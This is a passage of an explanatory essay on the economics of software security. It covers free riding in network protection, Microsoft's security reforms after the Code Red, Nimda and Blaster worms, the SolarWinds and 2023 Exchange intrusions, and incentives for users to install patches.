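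Anderson and Moore apply these cases to security work. Writing a correct program can be a weakest-link task, because the most careless programmer needs to introduce only one vulnerability. Testing depends more on everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. Writing a patch is close to a best-shot task, because one good patch serves everyone, as the Berkeley group's did in 1988. The same is true of repairing a free shared component. Keeping a worm out of a network whose machines trust one another is a weakest-link task.

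Who does the work also depends on who can commit first. When reliability depends on total effort, a participant that moves first may do nothing and leave the work to another that cares enough to do it anyway. Varian finds that reliability is then the same as when everyone decides at once, or lower if the participant that cares more leaves the work to one that cares less.

### Protection that works like a vaccine

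Kunreuther and Heal's most pessimistic results assume that protection doesn't block infections from neighbours. That assumption fits a firewall at the edge of a company's network, which does little to stop a worm that arrives from a trusted machine, as the Morris worm sometimes did. A patch works more like a vaccine, because it stops any worm that relies on the flaw it fixes, wherever the worm comes from.

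In that case, protection is instead worth less to a firm when its neighbour is protected. With the numbers from the two-firm example, an effective patch is worth $280 to a firm whose neighbour is unprotected and only $100 to one whose neighbour has patched. If the patch costs $150, one firm installs it and the other free rides. Heal and Kunreuther note that tipping is impossible in this case because each person who gets vaccinated makes vaccination less attractive to the rest.

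Underinvestment is therefore usually milder when protection also stops contagion. Suppose protection costs $500 per machine on the ten-machine network. If it doesn't stop contagion, nobody buys it and each owner expects to lose $879. If it does, seven owners buy it and three free ride, though eight buyers would minimise total cost. Owners can still neglect to patch, as happened in 1988, but an owner who weighs the risk has more reason to patch when others don't.

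Lelarge explains the difference by separating how one more protected machine affects unprotected machines from how it affects protected ones. Both groups may benefit, but the incentive to join the protected group can still fall as that group grows. If the incentive rises instead, the parties typically face a coordination problem, and the equilibrium can be much worse than the best outcome.

Free riding can also leave protection to the wrong parties. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) gives an example in which one central computer is connected to four others and an infection starts at a random machine. The cheapest arrangement is to make the centre immune, so that an infection can't spread through it, and protect the outer machines lightly. In the paper's equilibrium, the centre has only a 20 percent chance of being immune, while the outer machines are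 completely protected.

The centre underinvests, and the others overinvest to make up for it. This leads to fewer infections than in the best arrangement, an average of 0.16 instead of 0.64, but total spending on protection is more than three times as high. Acemoglu and colleagues show that underinvestment is general when all participants occupy similar positions and behave alike, and also in networks with few loops if the cost of protection rises steeply enough.

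### Attackers who choose their targets

The discussion so far has assumed that infections start at random, but some attackers choose their targets. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may rob the house next door, so the alarm's owner gains partly at the neighbour's expense. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with LoJack, a hidden device for finding stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it discourages them from stealing any car. According to a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, buyers of LoJack received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society.

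Visible protection can therefore lead to overinvestment. In a version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the attacker sees everyone's defences and strikes where an attack will do the most damage. Each participant then spends partly to divert the attacker to others, who respond by spending more, in what the paper calls an arms race. This happens only if the attacker can choose targets easily. If precise targeting is hard enough, attacks are nearly random and participants underinvest again. In Pym and colleagues' model, by contrast, better defences make some attackers give up, which helps everyone.

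Deliberate attacks also complicate the argument about large firms. In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) simulated networks of 64 machines divided among different numbers of owners. An attacker picked one machine after seeing the defences. When contagion was weak, owners tended to overinvest, and the worst results came when every machine had a separate owner. Each owner defended its machine slightly better than the next-weakest one until all were fully defended.

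When contagion was strong, the main problem was underinvestment, which in the artificial networks was worst with a moderate number of owners. Results with 64 owners were often close to the best possible. An owner of several machines gains little from defending one if the attacker then targets another of its machines, or a neighbour that would infect it. Central machines on the borders between owners could therefore go undefended. Merging many small owners into a few large ones could make security worse, even though a single owner of everything would have the right incentives. But this result assumes an attacker who observes the defences before choosing a target, whereas the Slammer worm chose addresses at random.

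*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that organisations spend too much on making attackers prefer other targets and too little on pooling their warning signs. No organisation can produce that combined picture alone, and any of them would benefit from it. A planner would move money from individual defences to shared detection.

Data on actual spending are scarcer. In *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, Shim (2010) predicts that firms overinvest against targeted attacks and underinvest against worms and viruses, then tests parts of the theory on Korean business surveys from 2007 and 2008. Firms that had suffered targeted attacks invested less in security than firms that had suffered untargeted ones. This fits poorly with the prediction of overinvestment but doesn't refute it, because attackers may have chosen those firms for their weak defences. The comparison also can't show whether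 either group spent more or less than was best for society.

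## Why software makers shipped insecure products and why Microsoft changed

A software maker owns few of the machines that its mistakes expose to worms. It loses much from an outbreak only if customers stop buying or make it pay for the damage. Around 2000, software licences disclaimed nearly all responsibility for damage, so the main danger to a maker was losing customers, and the economics of the industry made that unlikely too.

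### The race to become the standard

A program costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, so the maker with the most customers has the lowest cost per sale. An operating system also becomes more valuable as more people use it, which is called a network effect. Developers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it ran the most programs. Switching systems is expensive once a company's files, programs and trained staff all depend on one, a problem economists call lock-in. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, argue that these conditions tend to leave one firm dominant, so winning customers early matters more than almost anything else.

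Suppose two firms are releasing rival operating systems, and the winner will earn $2 billion. One firm has a 60 percent chance of winning if it ships now. Three months of security work would cut that to 45 percent, which costs the firm $300 million on average. Unless the work would save the firm more than that in later losses, shipping now is more profitable, even if worms then do billions of dollars of damage to other people. Anderson and Moore call "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

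Security can also put off the outside developers a new system needs, because strict limits on what programs may do make the system harder to write for. Its maker therefore omits those limits at first and leaves users to do much of the work of staying safe. Anderson and Moore expect the maker to add security once it dominates the market, perhaps more than customers need, and in a form that makes it harder for them to switch to another system.

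### Why customers didn't pay for safer software

Customers might still have rewarded a more secure product if they had been able to recognise one. The economist George Akerlof illustrated this problem with the market for used cars. In Anderson and Moore's version, a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Buyers therefore expect a bad car, and the price falls to about $1,000.

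Having more good cars doesn't solve the problem. If 90 of the 100 were good, the average value would be $1,900, which is still too little for the owners of good cars. But the result depends on how badly those owners want to sell. If they would accept $1,400 for a good car, every car in the original example could sell at $1,500.

Someone who can't tell which of two antivirus programs is better has no reason to pay $20 for the better one when the worse one is $10. A maker that spends more on engineering therefore can't recover the money by charging more, and Moore and Anderson say makers spend it on marketing instead. Certification by an independent laboratory should help, but companies have repeatedly gamed the main international scheme, the Common Criteria. The software market can be worse than the car market in one respect, because sellers often don't know how many flaws their products have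 either.

Prices for undiscovered flaws could give software buyers some of the information they lack about security. If researchers could sell a serious flaw in one product for $50,000 and a similar flaw in its rival for $1,000, buyers could infer that the first product was harder to break. Two companies, iDefense and TippingPoint, were buying flaws by the mid-2000s, but they didn't publish what they paid.

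Buyers also learn about a product's security when a worm spreads through it, though only after they have bought it. In 2001, two worms spread through Microsoft's web server.

### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

Code Red attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software, in July 2001, more than three weeks after Microsoft released a patch. Nimda followed on September 18. It spread through email, infected websites, shared folders and web servers, using flaws that Microsoft had patched about six and eleven months earlier.

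Within a week, the research firm Gartner told companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately, The Register (2001) reported. It suggested Apache and iPlanet, which had better security records and weren't under active attack. Moving to a server that wasn't under attack would have helped a company even if the new server had just as many flaws. Gartner's John Pescatore compared IIS to a Fiat, a car to buy only if you are prepared for frequent repairs, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*.

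Customers were less locked in to IIS, Microsoft's web server, than to Windows on their employees' desktops. A web page looks much the same to visitors whichever server delivers it, and Apache was free and already the most widely used server.

Microsoft reacted within days. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that the Windows division held internal security reviews in late September and early October and made conference calls to key customers. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms made some customers rethink their use of IIS. The worms also prompted the team behind one of Microsoft's programming tools to look for defences the tool could add to software automatically. That autumn, the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for online services, stopped work to take security training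 and look for flaws. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's chairman.

On January 15, 2002, Gates sent all full-time employees a memo making Trustworthy Computing the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. When employees had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security." He warned that without Trustworthy Computing, people wouldn't be willing or able to use Microsoft's other work, and that a flaw in one product now damaged customers' opinion of the whole company. He also cited the September 11 attacks and the previous year's computer viruses as reminders that critical infrastructure needed protection, but he didn't mention lawsuits or regulation.

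Gates cited recent changes to Outlook, Microsoft's email program, as a good example of choosing security. The Register replied sarcastically that it had taken years of public humiliation to get Microsoft to stop Outlook from launching dangerous attachments automatically.

In early 2002 Microsoft interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers to train them and review the Windows code. Gates later told customers that the halt cost more than $100 million and lasted nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft had expected (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). The cost was about $12,000 per engineer, but only about a third of 1 percent of Microsoft's revenue that financial year, which was roughly $28 billion. Microsoft then reviewed Office and its programming tools.

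### Slammer, Blaster and a firewall that was already on

Slammer struck in January 2003, a year after the memo. It exploited a flaw in database software that Microsoft had released before its security campaign. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. According to the company's *Sasser Worm Anniversary & MSRC Learnings* (2005), the outbreak prompted it to write a plan for responding to security emergencies.

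Blaster appeared on August 11, 2003. Errata Security (2013) describes it as the first worm to threaten every Windows desktop in its default configuration. Microsoft had released a patch on July 16, so owners had 26 days to install it before the worm arrived. A Chinese group published an exploit on July 25. Microsoft later put the number of infected computers at 8 million or more.

The flaw was also in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released that April after the halt and the code review. So the review had missed a flaw that caused one of the largest outbreaks up to that time.

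Blaster hit households as well as companies, and both complained to Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Blaster's Birthday* (2009), an employee recalls that people walked into the company's offices and demanded that someone remove the worm. Within days, business customers came too, and some literally screamed about what Microsoft had done wrong.

In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a monthly schedule, which let companies plan for them. It also turned the methods of the 2002 halt into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it works. Each product team gets a security adviser when planning begins. During design, the team lists what an attacker might want and how they might get it, which Microsoft's security staff considered the most valuable step. Programmers then check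 the code with automated tools, read through it for flaws, and feed it malformed data to see whether it fails. A separate security team reviews the software two to six months before it is finished.

Microsoft made the process compulsory in the summer of 2004, as Lipner recalled. The requirement covered software that would connect to a network, handle personal data or run in an organisation. Stand-alone games for young children were exempt, as long as they didn't weaken the security of the system they ran on.

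Microsoft's most direct measure against worms was probably Windows XP Service Pack 2, an update to its desktop system released on August 6, 2004. Windows XP already had a firewall, which blocks incoming connections that the computer didn't start, but owners had to turn it on. Service Pack 2 turned it on by default, a change that CRN's *Gates Updates Customers On Microsoft's Security Push* had reported that spring. A worm like Blaster must open a connection to its victim, so a firewall can stop it even if the owner hasn't installed the patch.

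Firewalls on some machines can make the others much safer, even if the owners of those others do nothing. In the earlier example of 10,000 vulnerable machines, one infected machine became more than 970 after ten hours. If firewalls protected 9,000 of the machines, only about one attempt in ten would succeed. Infections among the remaining 1,000 would grow by about 10 percent an hour, reaching two or three after ten hours.

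*Microsoft Slowly Delivering on Security Promises* (Cherry, 2004) notes that Microsoft delayed several other promised features, including better patching, at about the time it released the service pack. Many machines also still ran without the latest patches, which left them open to worms such as WannaCry in 2017.

### Whether the software improved

In 2004 Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins, its public notices of flaws and patches, before and after it adopted the new methods. The Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important.

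| Product | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

IIS, Microsoft's web server, improved the most relative to its reputation. Lipner and Howard counted one security bulletin for it in the two years after version 6 came out, and that bulletin was for a component that customers had to install separately.

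Microsoft chose these comparisons itself, and a bulletin can cover more than one flaw. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but thought it was too early to conclude that the process worked. In a later Microsoft count, reported by eWeek, Windows 2000 had 62 bulletins and Windows Server 2003 had 24. The difference was still large, but the newer system had 39 percent as many bulletins as the older one, up from 23 percent in the first comparison.

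Microsoft's total number of bulletins didn't fall at once. It issued 100 in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). This is surely partly because a company that looks harder for flaws finds more of them, and because customers keep using old software for years after a new version appears. Researchers had more reason to look for flaws in Windows after Blaster, so the drop for the newer products is probably real.

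It is harder to tell whether the work paid for itself. CERIAS's *What security push?* reports a Microsoft employee's unverified claim that responding to a major flaw often cost nearly $1 million in staff time, product changes and customer support. If the claim is true and each bulletin stood for one such flaw, the table's 47 avoided bulletins saved Microsoft about $47 million, less than half the cost of the Windows halt alone. To break even, Microsoft would have needed to gain the rest elsewhere, most plausibly from customers who stayed.

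### What a vendor loses when a flaw becomes public

One way to estimate a vendor's private loss from a software flaw is an event study, which compares how the vendor's shares moved around the announcement with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. In 2007, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal used this method on 147 announcements of flaws and found that the vendor lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on average. Losses were larger for small vendors, vendors in competitive markets, and vendors that had no patch ready.

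For a vendor worth $10 billion, 0.6 percent is $60 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. But the fall in share price reflects only what investors expect the vendor to lose. It leaves out harm to other people, such as a passenger whose flight is cancelled, unless investors expect the vendor to pay for it. The smaller losses in less competitive markets also fit the argument about lock-in, since customers there have fewer alternatives.

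The loss may not last, either. Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* describes a later analysis that found a larger average fall of 4 percent after a company disclosed a vulnerability, but the shares recovered within a month. For 40 percent of the companies, the price didn't move at all.

Publicity might also make vendors patch faster, by making delay more harmful to them. Customers learn that they are exposed, but so do attackers. Ashish Arora and co-authors estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Anderson and Moore, summarising related work by Arora, add that attacks rose at first but the number of reported vulnerabilities declined over time.

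The Shape of Code (2016) plotted raw data that Arora and his co-authors had shared on how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch. The curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching. The original estimate could still be right. For instance, if researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, vendors would fix those first whatever the effect of publicity. The estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for differences between publicized and privately reported flaws.

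Publishing a working exploit is more drastic than announcing a flaw and has less evidence in its favor. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

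Researchers have disagreed about whether finding and patching flaws helps. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if a program has very many flaws, removing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. He added that frequent patching could even do harm, because attackers often work out exploits by studying patches. Blaster fits this second point, because its exploit appeared nine days after the patch. But Andy Ozment found that different people tend to rediscover the same flaws, so fixing a flaw can remove one that attackers might have found themselves. He and Stuart Schechter also found that the discovery of flaws in the unchanged core of OpenBSD, a free operating system, slowed over several years.

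### What moved Microsoft

Microsoft has usually said that its customers and the worms led it to change. Its *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the Gates memo to attacks including Code Red and Nimda, and Lipner and Howard put market forces first among the reasons for vendors to improve security. The dates support this account, although a company has an interest in saying that it listens to its customers. The internal reviews began within about two weeks of Nimda and within days of Gartner's advice, and the memo followed less than four months after Nimda.

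A large customer could threaten to take its business elsewhere, as the US Air Force did. Its chief information officer, John Gilligan, controlled a technology budget of $6 billion a year. In an interview reproduced by Information Security News in March 2002, he warned that he would give his business to whoever offered better security. His warning came after the memo, so it can't have prompted it, but it could have helped keep Microsoft to its promise. Gilligan complained that the Air Force spent more on patching its systems than on buying the software, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*.

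The Air Force stayed with Microsoft and negotiated a contract worth roughly $500 million over several years, covering about 525,000 computers and including a specially configured version of Windows. Lopez reports in *New agreement will strengthen network security* that Gilligan described security as the main reason for the deal. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004) was scathing because the Air Force had responded to flawed software by seeking better terms from the company that made it.

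Both readings are partly right. Lock-in probably made leaving too expensive, but a contract worth five times what the Windows halt cost still gave the Air Force bargaining power. A household with one computer had no such power, but it benefited when Microsoft made a safer setting the default for everyone. It would have gained nothing from improvements that went only to the Air Force.

There is less evidence that Linux, the free rival to Windows, drove the change. In the memo, Gates named Linux only as one of several systems in which people kept finding flaws. Apache, which often ran on Linux, was a more immediate threat because Gartner was telling Microsoft's customers to consider it.

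A less flattering explanation, based on Anderson and Moore's theory, is that Microsoft added security because it had won its market and could now use security to lock customers in. Critics had some grounds for this view. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a project to build security features into computer hardware, which opponents feared would also let copyright holders control what people did with their machines. But Microsoft had dominated desktop computing for years before 2001, so dominance alone doesn't explain why it changed course that autumn. A firewall also does little to keep customers from switching to Linux.

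The worms increased Microsoft's own losses until spending $100 million on prevention seemed worthwhile, and that spending also made other people's networks safer at no charge to them. This is roughly what Dourado's argument about inframarginal externalities predicts. The incentive worked because Microsoft, as a single firm, could change the default settings on a vast number of machines, and because buyers could link each outbreak directly to its products. But it took effect late, and the company's attention to security slipped again in later years.

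Waiting is sometimes reasonable. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore in which a firm doesn't know where attackers will find it easiest to get in. The firm can do best by protecting little at first and then repairing the defences that fail, because it avoids paying for protection it never needed. In the model, the firm that waits also suffers the attacks. But when Microsoft waited, much of the harm fell on people who ran its software and on others, such as the passengers stranded by Slammer, who may never have bought it.

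## How decisions inside a large firm delay fixes

A company can fail to make a fix that is worth more to it than it costs, because the employees who would have to make it have their own careers and budgets to protect. Some of the best evidence comes from Microsoft after 2016 and concerns two espionage campaigns: the SolarWinds intrusions, which became public in December 2020, and the theft of US officials' email in 2023. People directed both attacks, so neither was a worm, but a news investigation and a government inquiry described Microsoft's internal decisions behind them in unusual detail.

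### Why prevention earns little credit

Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance each year of leading to a serious attack. One manager spends the year fixing it, while another, whose software has the same flaw, launches a new feature instead. There is a 90 percent chance that neither suffers an attack that year. In that case, their boss sees a new feature from the second manager and nothing from the first. If the second manager changes jobs after two years, there is an 81 percent chance that no attack has happened by then. But if nobody fixes the flaw, the company has a 65 percent chance of at least one attack over ten years.

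Khalid argues in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* that executives tend to spend on security after an attack rather than before one, because the benefit of prevention is an event that doesn't happen. The paper cites a Europol study in which many chief executives put off major security investments until their own firms suffered an attack.

At Microsoft, pay and promotion made this worse. Former employees told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. The pressure was strongest in Azure, the cloud computing division, which was trying to catch up with Amazon. Nate Warfield, who joined Microsoft's security response centre in 2016, said that people in Azure won promotions for releasing something new, not for fixing security bugs.

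Microsoft's response centre decides which reported flaws need fixing. Former staff said the centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and never had enough people, so they learned to look for reasons to close a case without a fix. They could promise a fix in the next version of the product, which might be years away. They could also say the flaw didn't cross a "security boundary". Outside researchers eventually made T-shirts mocking this term, which for a long time had no formal definition.

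### The login flaw

ProPublica's 2024 investigation centres on Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a technology company, he began studying a Microsoft program that let employees log in once to use both their office's servers and cloud programs. The program confirmed each user's identity with a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Harris found that an intruder who broke into the office server could copy the key and forge passes for anyone, including administrators. Cloud services would accept the forged passes, and the logins would look ordinary in the logs.

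The response centre's staff declined to act, reasoning that an attacker would first have to break into the office server, which they considered the security boundary. Harris thought this made no sense. Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data, but the flaw made the cloud only as safe as the customer's own servers.

Harris then went to the team that managed the login products. By his account, everyone agreed that the problem was huge, but nobody wanted to fix it quickly. He proposed telling customers to turn off single sign-on, which let people log in only once, until Microsoft had a permanent solution. A product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers. Turning off the feature would also have stopped federal employees from using their compulsory smart cards to reach the cloud, which could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar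 Pentagon contract. Microsoft would also have lost an advantage over its rival Okta, whose users had to log in twice. Harris recalled the manager describing the choice as a business decision, not a technical one.

In 2017 the security firm CyberArk published a description of the same attack. Harris went back to both teams and got the same answers. When he appealed to his superiors, one of whom oversaw the response centre, they told him to take the problem back there. He did persuade the New York Police Department to turn off the feature.

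Harris left in August 2020 for CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had used the flaw to steal data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering a permanent alternative in 2022, about five years after the product manager first mentioned one to Harris.

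Much of this account depends on the memory of a man who now works for a competitor. But three colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, a New York police official confirmed meeting with him, and Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. The company replied that its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus." CyberArk's account gives this some support. It said that when it raised the flaw in a private chat with about ten researchers from various companies, the others were dismissive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told the Senate that the hackers had used the technique in only 15 percent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, though he acknowledged there were other victims.

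Staff turnover doesn't explain this case. When the hackers' campaign began in 2019, Harris and at least one of the executives who had turned him down still worked at Microsoft. Harris, who had given the warning, had left by the time anyone discovered the campaign.

### The signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the hackers got in. The Board was a US panel of government and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents.

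The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Cloud companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts but still did it by hand for consumer accounts. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no automatic system to replace them and no alert to warn staff that a key was getting old. The 2016 key, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked two years later.

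This is a clear case of people getting no credit for prevention. Customers notice an outage at once and the team responsible has to explain it, whereas an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. An automatic alert would also have kept working after the people who had stopped replacing keys moved to other jobs.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's signing keys, so the company listed the consumer and business keys together. It didn't adequately update the software that its teams and partners used to tell the two kinds apart, and the business email system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The weakness came from the way several systems worked together, so a team checking only its own product could easily have missed it.

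The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. In September 2023 Microsoft said the hackers had probably taken the key from a file created when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that such a file had contained the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. When the review ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

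The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It said the company had drifted from Gates's 2002 memo, and it advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

The comparison with other cloud companies is probably the Board's best evidence. Google, Amazon and Oracle had designed their login systems in ways that made forged or stolen tokens less useful. Each safeguard the Board recommended was already in use at one or more major providers, so the safeguards were practical for a company of Microsoft's size. But Google had rebuilt its system after a 2009 break-in, which Google's investigators later linked to the same hackers. It may therefore have had more reason than Microsoft to pay for the safeguards.

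### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the Board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier. By April 2025 Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the programme, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). At an assumed $200,000 a year per engineer, that would cost about $6 billion, or roughly 2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with about a third of 1 percent for the 2002 halt. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* nevertheless rejected the claim that this was the largest effort of its kind in history, because Microsoft hadn't stopped developing its main products as it had in 2002.

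Every Microsoft employee now has a security goal tied to performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft first considered security when setting executive pay in the financial year that ended in June 2025 (GeekWire, 2025). The figures in its 2025 proxy statement, a document for shareholders, imply the following targets for chief executive Satya Nadella.

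| Part of target pay | Amount | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | The directors' assessment |
| Rest of the bonus | $6.75 million | Mostly revenue and profit |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth and return to shareholders |

Security therefore accounted for 1.25 percent of his target pay. The directors scored it at 140 percent of target, which paid him $1.05 million out of a possible $1.5 million. Growth in revenue from Xbox games and services determined 15 percent of the stock award, or $7.5 million at target, ten times as much as security. A bad breach could also reduce the stock award by hurting sales or the share price, but that was already true before the initiative.

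Nadella's total pay that year was $96.4 million. It fell to $90.6 million the next year, and *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a drop in Xbox revenue helped reduce his cash bonus. The security measure shows executives that the board is paying attention, but it is too small to outweigh the rewards for growth. The goals in ordinary employees' performance reviews may matter more, since product managers decide which flaws to fix first.

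Microsoft has also tried to deal with flaws that have no single owner. Its *Securing our future* (2026) describes deputy security chiefs, a central register of risks, and an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, login settings and network together. Reviews that once took weeks now take hours, according to RTTNews' *Microsoft Unveils AI System To Automatically Detect And Fix Cloud Security Risks* (2026). Security engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the findings they checked, so the system raises few false alarms, though it may still miss flaws.

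THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reported that the initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve that have made significant progress. If the total hasn't changed, the other ten were further behind more than two and a half years after the launch. Microsoft also reports that phishing-resistant login protects 99.97 percent of its user-device combinations. Figures like this measure how widely the company has applied a protection, and only indirectly whether attackers get in less often.

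Attackers have continued to breach Microsoft's systems and products since the initiative began. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had entered its corporate email, and it later said they had also reached some of its source code. That breach came too soon after the initiative's launch to be a fair test of it. In July 2025, when the initiative was 20 months old, hackers broke into many organisations' own servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. Microsoft had released patches earlier that month, but they didn't fully fix the flaws, so it had to issue stronger ones. Because a well-run company can also get a patch wrong, the incomplete patches are only weak evidence that the old incentives survived.

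### Bad management or a correct calculation

A simpler explanation for the delays is that Microsoft may have judged its own interests correctly while other people bore the losses. On this view, the login fix was like the $5 million fix in the earlier example, worthwhile for society but not for the firm. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because larger penalties would change a firm's calculation but do less about a risk that nobody has calculated.

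The aftermath of SolarWinds supports the plainer explanation. Microsoft won a share of the Pentagon's cloud business, and its stock rose 106 percent between the attack's disclosure and ProPublica's investigation. It also developed a way to detect the consequences of forged tokens and included it in a paid product. Khalid describes a similar division of losses in 2021, when hackers broke into Exchange email servers at more than 30,000 American organisations. Customers lost an estimated $2.5 billion, while Microsoft's losses were mainly damage to its reputation and the cost of writing patches. The rise in the share price is weak evidence by itself, though, because the growth of Azure and AI could have hidden a large loss.

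The login flaw fits this explanation fairly well because the reasons Harris reports, the Pentagon contract and the rivalry with Okta, mattered to the company as well as to the manager. The signing key fits it badly, since leaving an old key in use won Microsoft no business and an alert about old keys would presumably have cost little money. Microsoft had already decided that automatic key replacement was worth having, but failed to finish it. The company also failed to protect itself from Russian state hackers, who got into its network during the SolarWinds campaign and later read its corporate email.

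Internal records from the time could partly settle why Microsoft delayed the fix. If managers estimated the company's own expected loss and found that a fix would cost more, financial incentives would explain the delay. If nobody made an estimate, or if managers ignored one that favoured the fix, the problem was organisational. Researchers could also compare how quickly Microsoft repairs flaws that mainly endanger its own business with how quickly it repairs equally serious and difficult flaws that mainly endanger customers. Much faster repairs to the first group would suggest that Microsoft's decisions depend on who bears the loss, while equally slow repairs to both would suggest poor management.

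Another test would be to reward some product teams for fixing flaws and leave other teams' rewards unchanged. If the rewarded teams fixed flaws faster while the company's own losses from attacks stayed the same, their old incentives must have contributed to the delay. The Secure Future Initiative can't serve as this test because Microsoft changed its rewards, assigned thousands of engineers to the initiative and came under government pressure at about the same time.

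## Why patches go uninstalled and cheap devices stay exposed

A patch protects nobody until people install it, however quickly the software maker releases it. Installing a patch takes time and can stop other programs from working. Owners who delay put their own machines at risk and leave them able to infect other people's.

*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models how users decide whether to patch. Each user compares the cost of patching with their own expected loss and ignores the infections they might pass on. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a free program. Its value to them ranges evenly from nothing to $100, and an infection destroys all of that value. Patching costs $9 in time and trouble. Each unpatched machine's chance of infection is proportional to the number of unpatched machines, and is 18 percent when half the users don't patch.

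A user who values the program at $50 expects to lose $9 by not patching, which is also the cost of patching. Users who value it more therefore install the patch, while those who value it less don't. Patching costs the users who do it $4,500 in total, and those who don't expect to lose $2,250, so the total cost is $6,750. Each unpatched machine also adds about $4.50 to other people's expected losses.

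Compulsory patching would make things worse. People who value the program at less than $9 would give it up, everyone else would pay $9, and the total cost would rise to about $8,600. A $3 rebate for patching would work better. Users who value the program at more than about $41 would then patch, and the total cost would fall to about $6,550. (The rebate itself only moves money from one person to another.)

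August and Tunca's results depend on whether users pay for the program. For paid software, a rebate is best for both society and the vendor when the security risk and the cost of patching are both high. If either is low, it is better not to intervene. For free software, a tax on use usually works best, and a rebate is better only when both the risk and the cost of patching are low. According to a seminar abstract of *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, compulsory patching generally reduces both vendor profits and social welfare.

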